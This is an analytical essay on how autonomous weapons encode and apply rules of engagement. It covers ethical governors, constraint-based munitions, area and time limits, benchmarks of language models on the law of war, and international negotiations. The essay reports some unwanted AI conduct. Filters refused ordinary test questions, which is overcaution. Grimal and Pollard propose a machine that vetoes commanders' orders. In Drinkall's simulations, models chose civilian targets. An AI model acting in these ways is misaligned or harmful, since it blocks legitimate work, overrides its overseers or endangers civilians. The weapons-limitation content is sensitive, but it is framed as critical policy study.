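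The governor's reliance on obligations is more awkward, because rules of engagement mostly permit force and leave soldiers to decide whether to use it. The governor fires only when a rule requires it, so someone has to change "you may attack convoys" to "you must attack convoys" before the mission, or the weapon will never fire. Holding fire by default is sensible, but rewriting the rule this way removes a pilot's freedom to leave a lawful target alone because the attack seems pointless or the convoy seems to be giving up.

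The most serious problem is that the governor depends on other software to identify targets correctly. That software supplies a description, such as "the target is a group of enemy soldiers", and a certainty score. If it mistakes a wedding for a group of soldiers and reports 97 per cent certainty, the governor will approve the attack even if every later step is logically correct. The algorithm has a branch for targets that have surrendered or been wounded, but something else must first recognise the surrender or the wound. Arkin's group acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption of the research, and argued that it would eventually be possible. The governor is therefore a good way to apply conclusions that are already correct, but it offers little protection against misidentification, the mistake most likely to kill civilians.

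### A machine that can only hold fire

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, two Australian researchers, made a much less ambitious proposal in *AI in Weapons*. They describe a weapon that uses artificial intelligence only to avert attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people signalling surrender, and they call it MinAI, for minimally-just autonomy. A person still chooses the target. In a later comparison with Arkin's governor, they explain that MinAI suppresses a human decision to attack, using a narrow set of constraints fixed in the code, so the system has less to interpret.

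The advantage of this software is that its errors don't make the weapon attack anyone the operator had not already chosen. If it misses a red cross on a roof, the attack goes ahead, as it would have without the software. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, the attack fails and a target survives. The governor lacks this advantage inside a robot that picks its own targets, because its approval is the last check before firing.

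The proposal protects fewer people than it seems to, because most civilians carry no symbol and, as the ICRC's examples showed, armies don't agree on what counts as a sign of surrender. An enemy could also paint red crosses on ammunition trucks. Operators may check less carefully because they expect the machine to catch their mistakes, which would make the first kind of error more harmful. Even so, the safeguard seems worth having on almost any guided weapon, though it doesn't replace the judgement of whoever selects the target, and its designers don't intend it to.

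In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard (2021) would extend the machine's veto much further. They propose "robot rules of engagement", a series of tests for deciding when a future machine should refuse an order. The machine would continually reassess proportionality and look for signs that revenge or self-preservation motivated the order. It would therefore have to make the assessment that is hardest to encode, and also infer a commander's motives.

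Grimal and Pollard compare their idea to the systems that push an aircraft's nose down when it is about to stall. As they note, a malfunction in one such system led to the worldwide grounding of the Boeing 737 Max in 2019. That system acted on readings from a faulty sensor and overrode pilots who were right.

### Golden Horde and its approved plays

In the US Air Force's Golden Horde programme, engineers modified small guided bombs to communicate with one another after release and jointly select from a short list of approved responses, which the Air Force called plays, as in American football. A play becomes available when the bombs meet predefined conditions. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the bombs did not use machine learning to decide what to strike and could not violate the rules of engagement loaded into them.

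According to the laboratory's January 2021 account of the first flight test, an F-16 released two of the bombs on 15 December 2020. The bombs established contact with each other, and their seekers detected a GPS jammer. Their software compared the jammer with rules of engagement that a mission planner had loaded, found that it was not the highest-priority target, and identified the two targets that were. But technicians had loaded the weapon software improperly, so the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, and both bombs flew to a fail-safe location that the planners had set in advance.

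The laboratory was pleased with the test, and it had some reason to be. The bombs applied their rules correctly, and when something failed they went to a place that people had chosen for that purpose. But the fault was in the link between the decision and the steering, and writing the rules more carefully would not have revealed it. A different fault in that link could have let the bombs receive new targets without the result of the rules check. The assurance that the bombs could not violate their rules also depends on what those rules contain. If a planner enters the wrong coordinates for a protected site, the bombs could follow their rules exactly and still hit it.

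Having few options makes review much easier. A lawyer can read a dozen plays and consider what each would do beside a school, but can't do the same for every action a robot might generate. But the bombs have no good response to a situation that none of the plays covers.

### Ranking rules that conflict

The examples so far each involved one rule, but real orders contain many, and these can conflict. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) gives an example from counter-insurgency campaigns. The Geneva Conventions protect medical vehicles that display a red cross or red crescent. Rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked civilian vehicles, even when the occupants appeared to be treating the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. An unmarked car collecting a wounded man lacks the marking but is doing the medical work that the marking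 exists to protect.

Logicians have a notation for such conflicts. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026), a paper about robots in general, uses one called defeasible deontic logic. "Deontic" means that it deals with what is permitted, required or forbidden, and "defeasible" means that a rule's conclusion can give way to that of a stronger one. A set of laws has three parts: facts, rules, and a ranking that determines which rule wins when two conflict. Schieman's case might look like this, with the double arrow marking a conclusion that another rule can defeat:

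- r₁: unmarked vehicle, collecting weapons ⇒ attack permitted
- r₂: vehicle, collecting wounded ⇒ attack forbidden
- r₂ > r₁

If both rules apply, the last line makes the weapon hold fire. Reversing that line would let it attack. The logic determines what follows from a ranking, but a person has to choose the ranking, and neither order is right in every case. If r₂ ranks higher, fighters can recover their weapons safely by bringing a casualty along, but if r₁ ranks higher, the weapon may kill a wounded man and the neighbours driving him to hospital. A soldier could watch what is loaded into the car before deciding whether to fire.

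Writing the ranking down still has some value, because whoever drafts the rules has to settle a conflict that they might otherwise have left to a frightened 20-year-old, and a reviewer can see what they decided. But Schieman, who teaches at West Point, argues that following the law is far more demanding than people tend to realise, though he doesn't say that machines can't overcome the difficulties. Legal rules range from narrow commands to broad principles, and they rely on words such as "reasonable". In naval and air operations, for example, Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. He points out that this rule is very restrictive if the standard of reasonableness is high and very permissive if it is low, so an engineer who encodes the word in effect decides how strict the law is.

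### Giving the rules to a language model

Language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, seem to avoid the need to translate rules into conditions because they can process the rules as written. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, tested this approach at a simulated military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones and ground robots. When a command or an alert arrives, their software compares the wording of the message with a list of rules and retrieves the three closest. A language model is given those rules and the robots' positions, and proposes what each robot should do. The same model, with different instructions, then checks whether the proposal complies with the rules.

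Four small language models were tested on ten commands. One command was to send everything to the east gate, which would break a rule that every gate must stay covered. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, succeeded on all ten and took about four seconds on average. Qwen-2.5-7B failed every command in the category meant to test the rules.

Ten commands are too few to establish much, and the design has two weaknesses that a longer trial wouldn't remove. It retrieves rules by similar wording, so an alert about an "unknown vehicle" might never bring up a rule about ambulances, which the model then couldn't apply. The same model also makes the proposal and judges it, so it may well repeat its own error. The problem of hostile intent remains too, because one rule depends on whether "hostile intent is confirmed by sensor evidence" and leaves the model to determine what would confirm it.

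Larger tests measure how accurately models answer questions about the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses 519 multiple-choice questions based on US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Average scores ranged from 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B to 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Models did well on identification and weapons control status, and worse on questions that required weighing one value against another. A few models refused to answer some questions, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered filters against violent content.

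One of the published questions shows the limits of such a test. In it, an attack would probably kill 15 civilians, and the expected military advantage is "significant". The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive in relation to the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. This accurately states the law, but a commander would still need to know whether 15 deaths are excessive. Johns and colleagues warn that the test leaves out sensor uncertainty and enemy deception, and that a high score doesn't show readiness for autonomous use.

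A model can also answer questions about a rule correctly and still break it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put three models through 90 simulated crises in which they had to act over several turns. All three chose civilian objects as targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, scored above 94 per cent on the questions set by Johns and colleagues.

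Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results in *WARBENCH*. They turned real conflicts since 1945 into 136 anonymised scenarios and asked nine models what to do. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for lawful conduct, and three language models used these to mark the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0 per cent of cases where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 per cent, and the small Llama-3.2-3B in 31.0 per cent. Most violations occurred because the model failed to identify that a constraint applied. The strongest models made subtle errors about proportionality, while the small ones often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

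The small models matter most here, because a drone without a radio link has to carry its own computer. To save memory and power, engineers often compress a model by storing each of its internal numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per number to 4, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. The compressed model still averaged about 17 seconds per decision on a powerful laptop, far too slow for missile defence.

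Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro were both tested and used as judges, which could have biased the scores, although each had only one vote of three and had to follow the experts' checklists. All nine models date from February 2026 or earlier, so newer ones, including small ones, may do considerably better. There are no scores for human officers on the same scenarios, so nobody can tell whether they would do better or worse than 92 per cent. For now, the results support using a large model to flag legal problems for a person who will make the decision, but not letting a small model decide alone on board a weapon.

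### When commanders change the rules

Soldiers can follow a new rule as soon as someone radios it to them. For a weapon, staff must turn the new rule into conditions, test them, load them into every copy of the weapon and check that they loaded correctly. The loading step went wrong for Golden Horde. A weapon already flying without a link will keep applying the old rules until it strikes something, lands or runs out of fuel.

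The effect of this lag depends on whether the rules have been loosened or tightened. In February 2025, CBS News reported that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had eased limits on air strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields and given commanders more freedom to approve them. That September he told generals and admirals that American forces would no longer fight under "stupid rules of engagement". A weapon still programmed with the earlier, stricter rules would have passed up some targets that its commander was now free to attack. This could endanger troops relying on it, but it wouldn't cause an unauthorised attack.

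Outdated rules are much more dangerous when the new rules are stricter. In June 2025, hours after a ceasefire between Israel and Iran was due to begin, President Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home. Israel hit one radar site and dropped the rest of a planned attack. Aircrew could receive the change of orders in flight, but a radar-hunting drone without a communications link would have kept searching under rules that had been correct at launch.

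The American changes also show that much of a rule may never be written into the software. The February change was largely about who could approve a strike, which a target profile doesn't record. An officer who heard the September speech might reasonably have become readier to shoot, even though it didn't order fire on any particular target. A speech doesn't change rules already loaded into a weapon, and anyone worried about political pressure on targeting could see that as an advantage, at least until the rules are next updated.

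*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to track which rules a machine is using. A planner writes the mission order in the usual format and pairs its paragraphs with exact conditions that software can test. The officer who approves the order signs it electronically, and the system records that officer as the person who set its limits. Before the machine acts, a separate component checks the conditions and allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a named commander. For some kinds of attack, the rules can require approval from several officers' systems, so that one compromised component can't authorise force alone.

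Their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Before launch, the drone receives the conditions it must check on board, because its planners expect the link to drop. If headquarters withdraws the mission's authority while the link is down, the drone receives the message only when the link returns. In the meantime, its permission to act still expires at limits set in the original plan. The drone could therefore keep acting on withdrawn authority until it reaches those limits, and how much harm it could do by then depends on how tightly the planner drew them. The design would, however, give investigators a record of which version of the rules the machine had applied, which could be very useful after a wrong attack. The planner still has to find exact conditions for terms like "hostile intent".

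The policy behind the rules can also become outdated. The White House's deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed in early September, but in November Blycha and colleagues could find no public evidence of an update. Reviewers may therefore be approving weapons under a directive the government has already decided to replace.

Some rules are harder to update because nobody wrote them down. If engineers train a weapon to recognise enemy soldiers from thousands of pictures, the definition of an enemy soldier is spread through the trained software, so a lawyer can't edit it as a line of text. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that such a system becomes less accurate when legal definitions or military uniforms change after training. Staff could redraw a boundary on a map in minutes, but teaching the weapon a new uniform means collecting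 pictures, retraining the software and testing it again. Until that is finished, the weapon may be using an outdated definition of the enemy even if its map is current.

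## Limiting where, when and against what the weapon may act

A commander can check a boundary on a map without knowing anything about software. If no civilians are inside it, even a weapon with poor target recognition will have none to attack. Such limits reduce the number of bad choices a weapon can make, though they don't make it better at choosing. Much of the practical case for autonomous weapons depends on these limits.

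In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues sort the available controls into settings on the weapon, control of its surroundings and human supervision. Controlling the surroundings might mean declaring an exclusion zone at sea, or putting up fences and warning signs on land. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that users will need some combination of the three, depending on the weapon and the place. For weapons aimed at people, they doubt that weapon settings and control of the surroundings could ever be enough without supervision.

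### A search of 20 square kilometres

Suppose a weapon searches 20 square kilometres for armoured vehicles. The area contains one real target and 10 civilian vehicles of similar size and shape, such as lorries and excavators. The weapon has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking each civilian vehicle for a target.

If a search covers ten civilian vehicles and each has a 2 per cent chance of a false match, the expected number of false matches is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, or one in every five searches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match in a search is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. The table shows how that chance changes with the limits.

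| Search | Similar civilian vehicles | Chance that each matches | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 20 square km | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 18% |
| Half the area, vehicles evenly spread | 5 | 2% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Half the area, leaving out a village with eight of the vehicles | 2 | 2% | 0.04 | 4% |
| Original area, longer search in which ten more vehicles arrive | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 33% |
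| Original area, stricter target profile | 10 | 1% | 0.1 | 10% |

Halving the search area halves the expected number of false matches and nearly halves the chance of having any. But if planners have no idea where the armoured vehicle is, there is an even chance that it lies outside the smaller area. The ratio of false matches to real targets found then stays the same, and sending a second weapon to search the other half brings the total risk back to 18 per cent. A smaller area improves that ratio only if somebody knows where the target probably is, or where the civilians are, as in the row with the village.

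The 18 per cent figure is also correct only if the errors are independent. If all ten vehicles are the same model of excavator, the weapon may match all of them or none. The expected number of false matches is still 0.2, but it now comes from a 2 per cent chance of ten at once.

### Seven limits and what each one leaves out

An area limit substitutes for somebody's judgement about who else is likely to be there. It needs a buffer, because a target just inside the line may be next to a house just outside it. If the search area is a box of 5 by 4 kilometres and every strike must fall at least 300 metres from the edge, the usable box shrinks to 4.4 by 3.4 kilometres, so the buffer takes up about a quarter of the area. The other military drawback is that enemy vehicles can drive out of the box. The limit does not protect a civilian inside the line or stop a bus from crossing it after launch.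 It also works only while the weapon's navigation is accurate.

Because of that bus, an area limit needs a time limit as well. The time limit replaces a commander's continuing judgement that the information behind the launch is still good. In the table, a longer search in which ten more vehicles arrive raises the chance of a false match to 33 per cent. Boulanin and colleagues would therefore allow a long search only with a narrower target profile and tighter limits on area. The drawback of a time limit is that an enemy can wait until it expires. A radar crew that suspects a Harpy is overhead can switch off its radar, and much of the value of the Harpy's nine-hour endurance is that it may outlast the crew. Limiting a Harpy to 20 minutes would make it safer but much easier to defeat, and even that limit would be too long if refugees arrived after five minutes.

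Restricting the type of target substitutes for a person's judgement that an object is military. In the example, a stricter profile that cuts the false-match rate to 1 per cent helps as much as halving the area. It will usually also miss more real targets, such as a tank under branches or one whose crew has welded a cage to the roof. Boulanin and colleagues warn that no profile built on technical characteristics can keep up with legal protection, which changes with what people do and how they use things. Planners can add a no-strike list of schools and hospitals, but it will cover only the places that somebody has mapped.

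A cap on the number of attacks allows a check on what the weapon hit before it attacks again, as a soldier can check between shots. Suppose the weapon in the example has one warhead, always recognises the real target, meets the 11 vehicles in random order and attacks the first match. It will then hit a civilian vehicle about 9 per cent of the time instead of 18, because on average half of the civilian vehicles come after the real target. But attacking a column of a dozen tanks will take a dozen weapons or a dozen fresh approvals. A cap can't prevent the first mistake, and it does little if it applies to each weapon separately, since ten drones with one warhead each can still make ten mistakes.

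A weapon can be designed to abort when identification is uncertain, much as a soldier might hesitate. The designer might require the radar and the camera to agree, or make the weapon break off if a person appears beside the target. If a camera rejected nine in ten of the radar's false matches, the rate in the example would fall from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent and the chance of any false match to about 2 per cent. The gain may be smaller in practice, because an excavator that resembles a tank on radar may resemble one on camera too. The weapon will also abort some attacks on valid targets, especially in bad weather, and an enemy who learns what triggers an abort can trigger it deliberately. The safeguard does not prevent mistakes the software makes with high confidence. It also requires a safe place to divert the weapon, since a missile that breaks off two seconds before impact will still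 come down nearby.

Recall is the only one of the seven that brings a person's judgement back in after launch. It lets an operator respond to a ceasefire, or to the bus. It requires a radio link, which an enemy can detect and jam, and people to watch the weapon. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to oversee robots safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload and one safety officer. A single drone with one payload would need three people, and a small drone strike in Ukraine typically takes three to six. Ten such drones would need 21. An army that bought autonomous drones to save on pilots will want fewer people watching, but then some errors are likely to go unnoticed. Recall can't prevent an attack that the operator doesn't see coming, or one that happens before the order arrives. The order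 can take from milliseconds to minutes to arrive, depending on the link.

A weapon that finds no target can be built to destroy itself. This replaces a human decision about where the unused warhead should end up, and it keeps live explosives out of fields where children might find them. The military loses the weapon, which matters more for an expensive missile than for a cheap drone. Some designs could instead switch off or return to a set place. Self-destruction happens only after the search has ended, so it cannot prevent an attack on the wrong target. The falling debris can also cause harm, and the mechanism sometimes fails.

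### Brimstone gets a person back

Britain's Brimstone missile had most of these limits from the start, but the Royal Air Force (RAF) still found that a person needed to pick the target. Its designers wanted a missile that a fast jet could fire at columns of Soviet armour and that would use a radar in its nose to find the tanks by itself in any weather.

*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by an RAF squadron leader, lists what the crew entered before launch: the target's position, the points where the missile should start searching, stop searching and destroy itself, and the mode of attack. The missile flew the first part of its route without searching, so it ignored any vehicles it passed. It then switched on its radar, looked for armoured vehicles and attacked one if it found a match. If it found none before the stop point, it flew on to the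 self-destruct point.

According to CSIS, crews could use this method against targets beyond the aircraft's line of sight, confining the missile to a designated "kill box". They could also designate a particular target before release. Missiles fired at a column could each attack a different vehicle by counting along it. Up to 12 missiles fired from one aircraft at a wider group would each search a slightly different patch of ground.

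In the RAF's trials in 2005, 21 of 22 missiles hit targets that the testers had set out for them. Mulholland gives no figure for how often the missiles would have avoided hitting something that was not a target, such as a bus.

Brimstone entered service in 2005, when British forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan and there were no tank columns to attack. FlightGlobal reported that the missile's radar seeker was incompatible with the rules of engagement there. Defense Media Network's *Dual-Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat* explains that a school bus full of children looks much the same to this radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. A smaller kill box would have contained fewer buses, but the insurgents drove on the same roads as everyone else. Self-destructing when it found no target did not help, because the danger was that the missile would find a civilian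 vehicle and attack it.

In 2007 the RAF urgently requested a second seeker that follows a laser spot, and the dual-mode missile entered service the next year. A person could now choose the vehicle and mark it. Defense Media Network says the rules required someone to watch the engagement until impact. UST Media, describing later operations over Syria and Iraq, mentions only visual identification and lock-on before launch. A crew that keeps watching after launch can move the laser spot away if a child runs into the road.

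This made more work for the RAF and left its forces more exposed. Britton, Manchanda and Salmond, researchers at the British defence company QinetiQ, note that autonomous seekers reduce operators' work and the need for other scarce forces to support the mission. A laser-guided shot loses some of that benefit because someone has to find the target, identify it and keep a laser on it.

The old mode remained available. In September 2011, RAF jets over Libya fired about two dozen Brimstones in a radar-guided salvo at armour belonging to Muammar Gaddafi's forces near Sebha, the first time they had done this in combat. Observers saw seven or eight vehicles burning, and CSIS notes that no collateral damage was reported. NATO had located the armour beforehand, so people had already judged that group of vehicles, and the missiles only had to divide the vehicles among themselves. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE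 datasheet* (2025) still offers the fire-and-forget mode beside the laser-guided ones, while its earlier brochure, *Brimstone 18* (2018), advertises an operator in the loop "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". The same missile can therefore be acceptable in one mode and unacceptable in another, so a reviewer's approval of Brimstone settles little unless it specifies the mode and the surroundings.

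### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In a test in Ukraine around the middle of 2024, by contrast, ten drones reportedly flew to a contested area near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, and cut their communications link (Small Wars Journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, 2026). They searched using onboard artificial intelligence and attacked what they recognised, without a person approving the targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that at least two soldiers died.

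The account comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, and became public only in June 2026. He said that once his side has picked an area and launched the drones, "we know everything will be dead". Ukraine's government has not confirmed his account, and officially the country does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

If he is right, almost all the judgement was made in choosing the area. There were ten drones, which capped the number of attacks, and their batteries presumably limited how long they could operate. They were designed to work without the link that might have allowed a recall. If "everything" is close to literal, the target profile excluded very little. The chance of a false match for each person in the area whom it is unlawful to attack would then be near 100 per cent, instead of the 2 per cent in the earlier example, so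 the expected number of false matches would be roughly the number of such people.

There may well have been no civilians in the area, since this was a heavily contested part of the front, and a commander with recent drone footage of the field could have had good grounds for thinking so. But the choice of area offers no protection to wounded or surrendering soldiers, and some are likely to be present where ten explosive drones have just arrived.

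The Federalist Society's *Advancements in Drone Warfare Create New Challenges in Fielding Lethal Autonomous Weapons* argues that launching a drone with preset limits on area and time may satisfy the American requirement for human judgement, even if nobody intervenes during the mission. This is a plausible reading of Directive 3000.09, because the directive allows people to exercise their judgement in planning. The article concedes that the requirement becomes much harder to meet once combat is more complicated than a simple front line. The Bakhmut field was about as favourable a place for this method as a land war offers, but using it in the neighbouring town would be indefensible.

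It is also hard to check afterwards whether the commander chose the area well. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons flying without a link may leave no operator logs or video. Anyone who relies this heavily on an area limit should at least send another aircraft to inspect the result, to investigate possible violations and to learn whether the next area should be smaller.

### The limits that diplomats discussed in Geneva

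States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Their group of experts worked from a draft known as the rolling text. In the version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure human judgement and control through measures that include these:

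- Limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks that the weapon can carry out autonomously.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or fit it with a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it, or do both.
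- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The draft covers six of the seven limits above. It omits abort on doubt, even though a weapon without a link has no other way to respond to something unexpected near the target. It also gives no figures, so a perimeter could enclose 20 square kilometres or 20,000. The third measure offers a choice, so a weapon that destroys itself after nine hours would satisfy it even if nobody could recall the weapon before then.

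The wording is "should", so these are recommendations. A separate paragraph prohibits any use in which people cannot anticipate and limit the weapon's effects as the law of war requires. Read literally, the restriction to military objects would rule out attacks like the one near Bakhmut, but as a recommendation it is much weaker than the ban on targeting people that the ICRC wants. It would still allow attacks on the borrowed utility truck, which counts as a military object while soldiers are using it.

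The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Their chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented it to diplomats the following week, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the agreed elements require human judgement and control, specify how people exercise them, and add measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Russia said that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. A reviewer can therefore use the December list as a checklist, but an item on it can be cited as agreed only if it also appears in the September report.

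Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the final report, which covers human control before and during deployment, leaves a gap for weapons that nobody can observe. Once jamming cuts the link, the only human decisions left are those made before launch, by people who never saw the target. He thinks a commander whose weapon then kills unforeseeably is unlikely to face prosecution. He may be right about intent, which criminal courts usually require. But limits on area, time and target type are also set before launch, and a commander who set them carelessly has left a record of it. Specific written limits would probably make responsibility easier to establish, which is another reason to regret the lack of figures.

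In November the treaty's 128 member states responded to the report by telling the expert group to work on an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, but they put off deciding whether it will be binding, JURIST reported. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing law was enough. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", according to the conference president, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), so the states settled on "elaborate". Until at least 2028, national governments and commanders will therefore still largely decide how tightly to limit a particular weapon, within the existing law of war.

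### Limits set by the supplier

Some limits come from the companies that sell the software. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that the company wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. He thought such weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected to using current models to run them because the models were too unreliable. He offered to help the Pentagon improve them.

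The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Hegseth then announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. If both sides meant what they said, they wanted much the same thing in the short term. They disagreed about who should decide when a model is good enough.

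OpenAI published some of the terms of its own agreement with the Pentagon, which bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restricts less than it seems to, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI also agreed to supply its models only through the cloud, which is a more practical limit because a drone that has lost its link can't use a model in a data centre. The model could still help to choose the drone's targets before launch.

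Companies can also train a model to refuse certain requests, which works best when the request reveals its purpose. A model asked to find the excavators in an aerial photograph cannot reliably tell whether an insurer or a weapon will use the answer. Filters can block harmless requests too, as some apparently did with the test questions on military rules.

A supplier's veto has some merit while the supplier knows more than the buyer about how its models fail. But the supplier doesn't know the terrain or the mission, and it isn't accountable for troops who die because a weapon did not fire. Its veto also covers only its own products. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip.

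## When the surroundings differ from what the rules assumed

Designers build and test every weapon for a certain range of places, weather, objects and enemy behaviour, known as its operating conditions. Outside that range, a weapon can carry out a mistaken attack even if its rules are sensible and nothing in it has malfunctioned.

The usual way of testing recognition software can hide the problem. Colijn and Podar describe how engineers commonly split a dataset at random, then train the software on one part and test it on the other. If every picture comes from one province in summer, the test pictures do too, so a high score is little evidence of how well the software will work in the same province in January. Snow changes the outline of a vehicle. A thermal camera picks out a warm engine against cool ground, but around dawn and dusk the two can be nearly the same temperature. Harvest brings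 out large machines that nobody photographed in spring, and a long war leaves burnt-out wrecks in the fields.

### Thirty more lorries and a wet night

The weapon in the earlier example searched 20 square kilometres containing one armoured vehicle and 10 similar civilian ones, each with a 2 per cent chance of a false match. Suppose a bridge closes after launch and 30 more lorries take the road through the search area. Heavy rain also covers everything in mud, raising the chance of a false match to 10 per cent for each civilian vehicle.

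Assume that the weapon still has a 95 per cent chance of detecting the real target, which is generous in that weather. With n civilian vehicles and a false-match chance of p for each, the expected share of matches that are correct is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + n × p)

| Conditions | Civilian vehicles | Chance that each matches | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one | Share of matches that are correct |
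|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 18% | 83% |
| More lorries | 40 | 2% | 0.8 | 55% | 54% |
| Rain and mud | 10 | 10% | 1 | 65% | 49% |
| Both | 40 | 10% | 4 | 98.5% | 19% |

Each change alone makes the weapon much worse, and together they make it useless for its purpose. If it has one warhead, meets the vehicles in random order and attacks the first match, it will hit a civilian vehicle about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent under the planned conditions. The rule, the software and the boundary on the map are the same in both cases.

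The commander may not have been careless either. The figure of 10 vehicles could have come from a drone flight that morning, and the 2 per cent from properly run trials on dry ground. A shorter search would have left less time for the lorries to arrive, but the 2 per cent figure would still not have accounted for the mud.

### Why the confidence score may stay high

Recognition software usually attaches a score to each match, such as "tank, 98 per cent". A weapon could hold fire when the score drops. Strange surroundings sometimes lower the score, but the way software commonly calculates it doesn't guarantee that they will.

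In a common design, the software gives each class on its list a number for how well the picture fits, then converts the numbers into shares that add up to 100 per cent. If the numbers are z₁ to zₙ, the score for class i is

e^zᵢ ÷ (e^z₁ + … + e^zₙ)

Suppose an image classifier's list of categories contains only tanks, lorries and buses, and the camera is pointed at an excavator. Because of its tracks and long arm, the classifier might give it a raw score of 5 for tank, 1 for lorry and 0 for bus. Raising e to each score gives about 148, 2.7 and 1, so the final score for tank is 148 ÷ (148 + 2.7 + 1), or about 98 per cent. That figure means only that the excavator looks more like a tank than like a lorry or a bus. Engineers can add excavators to the list, but the same error can happen with any vehicle still missing from it, such as a combine harvester.

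Designers can also add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Yucen Lily Li, Daohan Lu and colleagues are sceptical of the most popular methods. They note that software trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture contains a feature that separates the two animals. Some methods treat uncertainty as a sign that an object is unfamiliar. They can wrongly flag a familiar tank because fog makes it hard to identify, and miss an unfamiliar excavator that the software labels with 98 per cent confidence. Other methods measure how far a picture lies from the training pictures, using features the software learned for telling the known classes apart. Those features may leave out what makes an excavator different. In the researchers'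 analysis, larger models, more data and training on odd examples did not remove the underlying problem.

Such checks are still worth having, since catching half of the unfamiliar objects is better than catching none. But a reviewer can't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the weapon is operating in the conditions it was built for.

Extra lorries cause a different problem, because they are familiar. Suppose testers found that 83 per cent of matches were correct under the planned conditions and adjusted the software to report that figure. With 40 ordinary lorries in the area instead of 10, only 54 per cent of matches would be correct, but the software would still report 83 per cent because no single picture shows that the road is busier than usual.

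Counting matches might show that the surroundings differ from what the rules assumed. If the weapon surveyed the whole area before attacking and aborted on finding four or more matches, it would abort fewer than one search in a thousand under the planned conditions, but about 77 per cent of searches with both the lorries and the mud. This assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be. The survey takes time and fuel, and a real column of tanks would also trigger the abort. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a weapon sent after a single vehicle.

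### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Tetiana Bubynets, an accounting student aged 19, died in hospital, and Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, later died of their injuries, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The New York Times published its investigation of the attack seven weeks later, and most other reports rely on it.

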